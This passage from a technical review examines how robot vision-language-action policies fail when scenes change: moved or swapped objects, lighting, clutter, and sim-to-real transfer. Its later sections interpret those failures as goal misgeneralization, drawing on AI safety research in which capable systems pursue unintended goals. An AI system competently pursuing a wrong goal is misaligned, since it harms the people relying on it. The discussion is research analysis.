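The last two columns show that the arm could usually make the required movement, so clumsiness can't explain most of the failures. The direct instructions had an advantage because the policies had been trained on them. But when Tien-Smith and colleagues reworded them, the three policies still succeeded in 70 to 90% of trials, compared with 48 to 65% for the original spatial instructions in the same scenes.

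The counting task has a large influence on the averages. All three policies failed every new pairing in that task, almost always by not moving. The drop from familiar to new pairings is between 21 and 28 points with the counting task included, and between 14 and 22 points without it.

The upside-down cup comes from a task where π0.5 chose correctly in 18 of 50 new pairings and GR00T-N1.7 in 17. If each scene held two candidates, as in the training demonstrations, guessing would have given about 25. In 75 of the 77 failures across the three policies, the policy chose the wrong one of two similar objects. The two weaker policies therefore seem to have preferred the wrong object, perhaps because they had learned which states each object was usually in when it was the target. Such a shortcut would link an object's name to its usual state instead of its usual place.

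The policies also moved the arm in all 120 trials where they should have stayed still because no object had the requested state or position in the row. As with removed targets in LIBERO, this is weak evidence of memorization, because no demonstration showed the robot declining to act.

### The juggling ball that stayed out of the bowl

In another test, Tien-Smith and colleagues checked whether a policy ties a task to the objects it was demonstrated with. They kept familiar kinds of instruction but used objects normally used in other tasks. Out of 100 trials per condition, successes fell from 64 to 55 for GR00T-N1.7, from 66 to 54 for π0.5, and from 70 to 53 for MolmoAct2.

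They caution that these are not paired scenes in which only the object changes, so other differences may have contributed. Chance may also explain some of the drop. All three policies did worse, but only MolmoAct2's drop is clearly larger than the difference chance would often produce between two sets of 100 trials.

One result is evidence against memorization. Every demonstration with a juggling ball ended with the ball in the bowl. When instructed to place the ball beside another object, none of the three policies defaulted to putting it in the bowl, although they didn't always place it correctly. A policy that had memorized a complete motion for the ball would have taken it to the bowl.

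This contrasts with the carrot and banana experiment, in which π0.5 usually repeated the skill it had learned with each object. The training data may explain the difference. In the carrot and banana experiment, each object appeared with only one skill. In *Spa-Bench*, some other objects had more than one destination, such as a green pen that went into the bowl in one task and next to a block in another, so the demonstrations taught the policies that an object alone doesn't determine where it should go. A third object seen from both cameras had a similar effect when Xing and colleagues tested π0 on a real arm.

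### Lighting and clutter on a two-handed robot

Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, ran their lighting and clutter tests on a real Dexmate Vega robot with two five-fingered hands. They trained a vision encoder, CAIP, mostly on videos of people, to match images with the hand movements that follow them. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy from scratch on 150 or 200 demonstrations per task, so the policy is not a fine-tuned VLA.

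For comparison, they also tested the same policy design with MVP, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, and with the encoder from the vision-language model Qwen3.5. The table gives average scores in percent over three tasks, with 12 trials per task and condition.

| Encoder | Original scene | Extra lamp | Dimmed lights | Two extra objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 52.8 |
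| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |

These scores, which Sharma and colleagues call success rates, include partial credit on two of the three tasks for steps such as completing one of two folds. The encoder made a large difference on the soap-dispensing task, where the extra lamp lowered the score from 93.8% to 8.3% with MVP but only from 100% to 93.8% with CAIP.

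The results don't show which change is worst. Dimmed lights did the most harm with CAIP and the least with MVP. Turning on a lamp is the one task without partial credit, so its counts are easy to interpret. With CAIP, the robot succeeded in 9 of 12 trials in the original scene, 3 with the extra lamp, 4 with dimmed lights, and 4 with extra objects. The 95% intervals are 9 to 53% for 3 of 12 and 14 to 61% for 4 of 12, which overlap too much to rank the three changes.

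### Ten thousand trials with one policy

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*. They trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation, then ran more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot with a single fixed camera. They changed one factor at a time and placed the objects at several positions in each condition.

The table pools five tasks for the version trained on scenes with varied backgrounds, lights, extra objects, table heights and camera positions. The intervals are calculated from the paper's counts as if all trials were independent, so they are approximate.

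| Change on the real robot | Successes | Success (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 of 120 | 50.8 | 42–60 |
| Lighting | 161 of 360 | 44.7 | 40–50 |
| Other objects of the same kind | 149 of 360 | 41.4 | 36–47 |
| Table surface | 136 of 360 | 37.8 | 33–43 |
| Two, four or eight extra objects | 91 of 360 | 25.3 | 21–30 |

Extra objects clearly did the most harm. Lighting did the least and may have done none, because its interval overlaps heavily with the one for the unchanged scene. A version trained without any variation shows the same order but succeeded in only 3.9 to 8.3% of trials in the four changed conditions. Jin and colleagues don't give separate results for each object position, so we can't tell how much moving an object mattered.

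Their training experiments directly test whether conclusions transfer from simulation to hardware. The researchers trained each version in the next table with a different kind of variation, then tested it in altered simulated scenes and on the real robot. The figures are averages over the five tasks.

| What varied in the training scenes | Altered simulation (%) | Real robot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4 | 7.2 |
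| Extra objects | 21.8 | 8.4 |
| Lighting | 26.0 | 12.9 |
| Background | 27.4 | 15.4 |
| Camera position | 32.6 | 20.8 |
| Table height | 38.6 | 26.6 |
| All five | 52.8 | 37.8 |

The order is the same in both columns, although the real scores are 12 to 15 points lower. In this study, simulation overestimated how often the policy would succeed but correctly showed which training data helped. The two most useful single changes were small shifts in table height, of at most 3 cm, and in camera position, of at most 1 cm. A new table height requires a different movement, so a policy can't fit those demonstrations by memorizing one path.

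Reinforcement learning in simulation also raised average success on the real robot, from 5.6% to 33.4% when the simulated scenes were unvaried and to 42.8% when they were varied. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning and imitation in simulation.

### Does the order of harmful changes hold?

Sedlacek and colleagues also used their simulator to rank 15 changes by how much they altered the progress of π0, π0-FAST and GR00T N1.5. The next table compares part of that ranking with LIBERO-Plus and the real-robot results.

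| Study | Setting | Order, largest effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Fei and colleagues | Simulation | Camera, starting pose, image noise, layout and lighting, background |
| Sedlacek and colleagues | Simulation checked on hardware | Unseen object (1st), object position (2nd), extra objects (3rd), camera (8th), lighting (14th), blur and contrast (15th) |
| Jin and colleagues | Real robot | Extra objects, table surface, other objects of the same kind, lighting |
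| Sharma and colleagues | Real robot | Differs between encoders |

Moving the camera is the most harmful change in LIBERO-Plus but only the eighth most harmful in *REALM*, probably because of the training data. The policies in *REALM* learned from DROID, whose real recordings come from unusually varied viewpoints, while LIBERO records each task from a single viewpoint. Moving the camera can still seriously hurt a real robot's performance when the training data covers few viewpoints, as in the test by Huang and colleagues.

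The effect of extra objects differs the most between LIBERO-Plus and the real robots. Adding objects hardly affected several LIBERO models, but it had the largest effect in the tests by Jin and colleagues. A policy that goes to memorized places can ignore clutter, so apparent robustness to clutter in LIBERO is a poor guide to how real robots will perform.

The finding that lighting ranks low among the scene changes that cause failure has better support, from both Jin and colleagues and *REALM*. In another detailed simulator, *RoboLab* (2026) found success rates of 90 to 100% under changes in shadow, colour and brightness. But Sharma and colleagues found large losses in their experiment, which shows that lighting can still disable a policy with an unsuitable encoder or too little variety in its training.

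Moving an object ranked second in *REALM*, lowering the progress scores of π0 and π0-FAST by 0.12 each. This drop is much milder than the collapse in LIBERO's swap test, but the comparison is limited because progress scores also give credit for partial success and the two tests move objects differently. *WLA³* (2026) reports that π0.5 averaged 66.2% on six real tasks with new object placements, lighting and backgrounds. None of these studies measures how often the gripper closes where the object was during training, so we can't infer from them how common that failure is on real robots.

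Changes to the scene may also combine differently on real robots. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT did worse under every pair of changes than expected from their separate effects. According to Jin and colleagues, an earlier real-robot study, *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* (2023), found that in most pairs the changes did not make each other's effects worse. That study tested older policies, so the different results may not be due to using real robots instead of simulation.

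### How many real trials would a ranking need?

Suppose two changes leave true success rates of p₁ and p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each change needs about

n = 7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

trials. To separate lighting from table surface at the rates Jin and colleagues measured, 44.7% and 37.8%, n is about 780, more than twice their 360. To separate table surface from extra objects, about 210 trials are enough, so their study was large enough to identify the worst factor but not to order all the others.

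With 12 trials per condition, a test is likely to detect only differences of roughly 50 percentage points. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026), a low-cost real-robot benchmark, runs each variant of a task once per policy. Its more than 800 trials took over 20 hours. At that rate, testing a single policy with 780 trials for each of five factors would take about 100 hours.

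## What do these failures say about the goal a policy has learned?

When the target object was moved in LIBERO-Object scenes, π0 reached for the place where the target had been during training, picked up whatever was there and dropped it in the basket. The object was wrong, but the reach, grasp and placement all worked. AI safety researchers call it goal misgeneralization when a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for the wrong end. Whether π0's wrong grasp is an example depends on what counts as having a goal, and on whether π0 could have picked up the right object.

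### A coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network by trial and error to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the character usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles. They contrast this behavior with a capability generalization failure, in which the system does nothing sensible in the new situation.

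Researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner, the mouse learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large. LIBERO's objects likewise start within small squares, which may be too small to make a policy look for the object. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. Those coins could be anywhere accessible in the level, so how far the object moves may matter more than how often it moves.

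Langosco and colleagues tested a formal definition in a small grid where a program moves from a start square to a goal square. For any path τ, they compare two probabilities:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Here η is the weight each goal or rule gets before the path is observed. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first formula than under the second. One test policy always went to the square where the goal had been in training, and the formulas gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The formulas gave a probability of only 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a single path and moved at random when it started elsewhere.

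This definition assumes that the system learns from rewards, whereas most VLAs learn from demonstrations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition for any learning system, with three conditions on its behaviour in the new situation:

- The behaviour doesn't fit the intended goal.
- It does fit some other goal.
- The system is capable of the intended task, which they provisionally take to mean that a little tuning would make it perform well, compared with learning from scratch.

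A system can show goal misgeneralization without representing a goal internally or wanting to reach it. In one of their examples, an agent learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. It shows goal misgeneralization when its partner visits the spheres in a wrong order, because it keeps following and collects penalties. When they flip the agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the edge of the map, which doesn't qualify because it achieves nothing that could count as a goal.

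### Four descriptions of a policy

For a robot policy, at least four descriptions are possible:

- It seeks the object that the instruction names.
- It seeks that object's training place, which is the instruction shortcut.
- It repeats the task that went with the scene in training, at the places where people demonstrated it. This is the scene shortcut.
- It has no goal. It maps images, words and arm readings to movements, and these movements are only reliable near the demonstrations.

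The table shows where each kind of policy should send the hand.

| Change | Seeks the named object | Seeks its training place | Repeats the scene's task | No goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target moved, old place empty | New position | Old place, closes on air | Old place, closes on air | A familiar movement if the input is familiar enough |
| Target swapped with another object | New position | Old place, takes the other object | Old place, takes the other object | The same |
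| Target removed | Searches or stops | Old place, closes on air | Old place, closes on air | The same |
| Another object named | That object | That object's training place | Original target's place | Depends on how much the new words change the output |
| Scene camera moved | Target, in its usual place | Target, in its usual place | Target, in its usual place | No particular place |

The last column is vague. A mapping from inputs to movements could be almost anything, so no single result can rule it out, and it explains little.

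The gripper counts in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* fit the other columns well, with OpenVLA-OFT repeating the scene's task and π0 moving to where the named object was in training. But OpenVLA-OFT repeats the task only in a narrow sense. If its goal were to get the salad dressing into the basket, its gripper should follow the bottle after a swap, and it didn't.

Removing the target is again a poor test, because no demonstration shows a robot searching or giving up.

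When the target moves and its old place stays empty, whether the hand reaches the target first depends on how far the target moved. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* moved three LIBERO-Goal objects to six new places each and grouped the trials by distance, with 40 trials in each of the two nearer groups and 100 in the farthest. The table gives the percentage of trials in each group in which the hand reached the target first.

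| Distance moved | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 cm | 5 | 42.5 | 80 | 100 |
| 20 to 30 cm | 2.5 | 0 | 50 | 55 |
| Over 30 cm | 0 | 0 | 3 | 24 |

π0.5 looks like a policy that seeks the object when the object is near its old place, and much less so when it is far away. The paper suggests an explanation. The part of π0.5 that generates movements attends less to the target when the hand is farther from it. The instruction may therefore send the hand to a familiar place, and the images may then correct the last part of the reach. On this account π0.5 mainly seeks a place, and its success at short distances comes from the correction.

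### Failures where the goals agree

Moving the camera tests a policy's skill. It doesn't show which goal the policy has, because the objects stay where they were and the first three descriptions all send the hand to the same spot. π0 failed most of the camera trials in LIBERO-Plus, so it seems to need familiar images even to reach and grasp an object that is where it was during training. This is much closer to the agent that got stuck when its view was flipped than to the character that ran past the coin. However, the success rate doesn't record where the hand went, and consistently missing to one side would be a different failure from wandering.

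π0 did even worse from a new starting pose, which also leaves every object in its place. In the grid experiment, failing from a new start indicated a memorized path, while going to the old goal square indicated a wrong goal. π0 shows both patterns. The simplest explanation is that π0 can head for a known place, but only from arm poses like those in its demonstrations. This also fits Li's experiments with joined tasks, where the route was new but both ends were familiar.

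### What a goal has to add

A policy's behaviour usually fits more than one goal. In CoinRun, a network that ran to the end of the level could have learned to move right, or to go to the wall next to where the coin used to be. Langosco and colleagues tested which by making the wall passable. The character ran through it in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall, so moving right is the better description of what the network learned.

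The training method uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each position. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

π0.5 may likewise have no single goal. In the swap test, the instruction's influence through the image favoured the object, while its direct influence favoured the old place. We could describe π0.5 as having both goals, with different strengths, but that only restates the results unless the strengths also predict what happens in other scenes.

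The same demand applies to simpler policies. "π0 seeks the place where the milk was in training" tells us more than "π0 makes this movement when it gets the word 'milk'" only if it also predicts other behavior, such as what the arm does after a push, around an obstacle or in a new combination of tasks. Describing the policy in terms of places succeeds in Li's orange juice experiment, because a list of whole movements wouldn't have predicted the arm's route from the wine bottle's old place to the stove. The failures from new starting poses count against this description, because a policy that seeks a place should be able to get there from more than one direction.

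The formal test doesn't settle whether a robot policy is pursuing a goal. In the grid, every accessible square was a possible goal. If every point on a table were a possible goal, any direct reach would look purposeful, even one by a factory arm playing back a recording. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful list of goals and weights is hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

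### Was the policy capable of the right action?

Shah and colleagues' third condition is the hardest to check, and results from studies of VLAs differ between models. π0.5 partly meets it. Pathway-Separated Guidance more than doubled its success rate in the LIBERO-Object swap test without any retraining, so in many of the failed trials the network already contained what the task required.

At longer distances, the same model also lacks skill. It failed most trials even when a program pushed the hand towards the target's true position, so a wrong goal can't be the only cause.

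Guidance barely improved π0's performance. This is weak evidence that π0 lacks the ability, because under the definition a policy also has an ability if a little fine-tuning can bring it out, and this experiment included no fine-tuning.

Zhou and colleagues take a harsher view of all these models and see no "genuine task understanding or environmental perception" behind the high LIBERO scores. For example, a policy could put the bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove, but it consistently failed when a single instruction asked for both. They infer that the model doesn't grasp how the steps of a task fit together.

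*Seeing Is Not Reaching* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that a policy may have learned to do more than its default behaviour shows. The evidence for π0.5 favours this view, since a policy that never perceived its surroundings couldn't have reached every target moved by less than 20 cm. The stove example is also compatible with this view, because π0 usually succeeded at recombined tasks once Li supplied the order and timing. A policy can therefore have learned both parts of a task and lack only the plan that connects them.

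But the two views conflict less than they seem to. Zhou and colleagues describe what the policies do without intervention, which is what matters most to someone relying on a robot. An ability that appears only when researchers intervene in the network doesn't help that person when a cup has moved, but it does change what the remedy should be. Nobody has shown such a hidden ability in OpenVLA-OFT, which reached 5% of even the nearest moved targets, and the harsher description may be right for that policy.

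Fang and colleagues found that in the INT-ACT tests, the robot's hand often came near the right object but then failed to grasp or place it, which is the reverse of goal misgeneralization.

### Moving the object during the reach

If a policy seeks an object, the robot's hand should change course when the object moves during the reach. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) tested this with ten released policies, including versions of π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot carries out five instructions in a row. When the gripper came within 6 cm of the target block, the test moved the block, for instance by 6 or 12 cm.

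In both successful and failed trials, the hand turned towards the block's new position within a few steps. It passed through the block's old position in only 27 of the 150 failures across the ten policies. In most failed trials, the policy therefore appears to have pursued the block without enough skill or time to finish. Pakdamansavoji labels this analysis exploratory because it wasn't among the hypotheses fixed before the main runs.

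The result is the best evidence of pursuit so far, but it doesn't contradict the findings from LIBERO. The "old position" here is where the block stood a moment earlier, not where it stood in training. The test scene was missing from the training data, and each instruction begins with the blocks wherever the previous one left them, so these policies had less opportunity to associate a block with one position. The block also moved only 12 cm, starting within 6 cm of the hand. That left it at most 18 cm away, close enough that local visual correction could explain the turn.

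The policies seem to do worse when the instruction changes mid-reach. Success was 9.4 points lower when the new instruction arrived during the motion than when it was given at the start (95% interval 3.6 to 16.4). This result, from 230 cases, is also exploratory, and the difference wasn't significant for any single policy.

Camera shifts showed the opposite pattern. X-VLA completed 82.8% of instructions with no change, 49.4% when the camera moved before the instruction began, and 63.8% when it moved during the reach. Across all changes to what the robot sees, including noise and lighting, policies lost 5.4 points less when the change came during the reach than when it came before the instruction. This advantage disappeared when Pakdamansavoji reset the arm and the policy's memory to the start of the instruction but left the view altered. These results are consistent with a loss of skill,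 because an arm already close to its target has less left to do from a misleading view.

### A response that fades

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, obtained a less favourable result with policies that had learned only from motionless targets. They measured how far the predicted grasp moves when the target does. If the target moves a distance λ in direction u, and F is the predicted grasp location, the response is

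G = u · [F(new position) − F(old position)] / λ

A policy that follows the target completely has G = 1, and one that ignores the target's move has G = 0. G is the fraction k from the earlier example of an incomplete correction.

ImageWAM, a world-action model, had an average response of 0.885 at the start of a reach and 0.063 after 48 actions. With the example's 1.5 cm tolerance, it could handle a target shift of up to 13 cm before the reach began, but only 1.6 cm late in the reach.

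FastWAM and ImageWAM could both do a task with two bottles, succeeding 100% of the time when the bottles stayed put. Moving the bottles after 24 actions, before either gripper had touched anything, lowered success to 66.7% for FastWAM and 72.9% for ImageWAM.

A policy whose goal was the object should respond to the object's position throughout the reach. Park and colleagues' explanation better fits a policy that has only learned a mapping from observations to actions. Every demonstration starts from about the same arm pose, so the data pair that pose with many target positions, but later poses occur only on the way to one target. No demonstration combines the pose halfway to the left bottle with a bottle on the right, so the network continues the movement that usually follows that pose. The CALVIN policies may respond better late in a reach because their data are more varied, but nobody has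 compared the two groups of policies on the same task.

The policy still has this ability, however. Park and colleagues edit the camera image to show the target where it will be at the moment of the grasp, and combine it with the arm's starting pose. The unchanged network then produces a suitable plan, which ordinary control software connects to the arm's actual position. They report that in simulation this beat every method they compared it with, including some trained on moving targets.

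Tests of this kind now exist for LIBERO as well. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) repeats a trial's actions exactly up to a chosen moment, then changes the scene and lets the policy continue. According to Pakdamansavoji, all fourteen policies tested lost 11 to 26 points, averaged over several kinds of change. *LIBERO-Dynamic* (2026) keeps objects moving at 3 to 9 cm per second in all forty tasks. In *Static In, Dynamic Out* (2026), ordinary policies commanded hand positions that lagged behind a moving object, while a policy trained on artificially generated motion kept up. A lag alone doesn't show which goal a policy has learned, since a policy that follows the object slowly and one that moves toward a fixed place can both fall behind.

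### Why the distinction matters for remedies

Langosco and colleagues consider wrong goals potentially more dangerous than lost skills, because a capable system pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than one that gets stuck. In a tabletop task, an arm that has lost the skill misses the bottle, while an arm with the wrong goal successfully picks up the wrong one.

Better skills can also make the effects of a wrong goal worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a system that plans using a model of the world and a measure of what is desirable. If the measure is biased, a better model helps the system plan more competently towards the wrong end. VLAs mostly don't plan this way, but if one had learned to target the wrong object, a more reliable grasp would still make it pick up that object more often.

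Training a policy to follow instructions better might have a similar side effect. *APT* (2026) first trains the movement-generating part of a policy on images and movements, then adds language, to improve how the policy follows new instructions. In the tests by *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, a policy trained this way reached a newly requested object first in 50.1% of trials, compared with 44.6% for π0.5. After a swap, it reached the target in 54.9% of trials, compared with 62.6% for π0.5. We would expect this if the words had become better at selecting a place, although the two policies may differ in other ways. The trade-off is avoidable, since another trained method, RSS, did better than π0.5 on both tests.

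Studies of VLAs rarely, if ever, use the term goal misgeneralization. They refer to shortcuts, spatial overfitting or memorization, and seldom test whether a policy was capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues called for research to estimate what fraction of features fixed in training lead to goal misgeneralization when varied in a test. LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO already vary such features one at a time. Using them to estimate that fraction would also require recording where the hand goes in each failed trial and testing whether a small amount of tuning corrects the failure.
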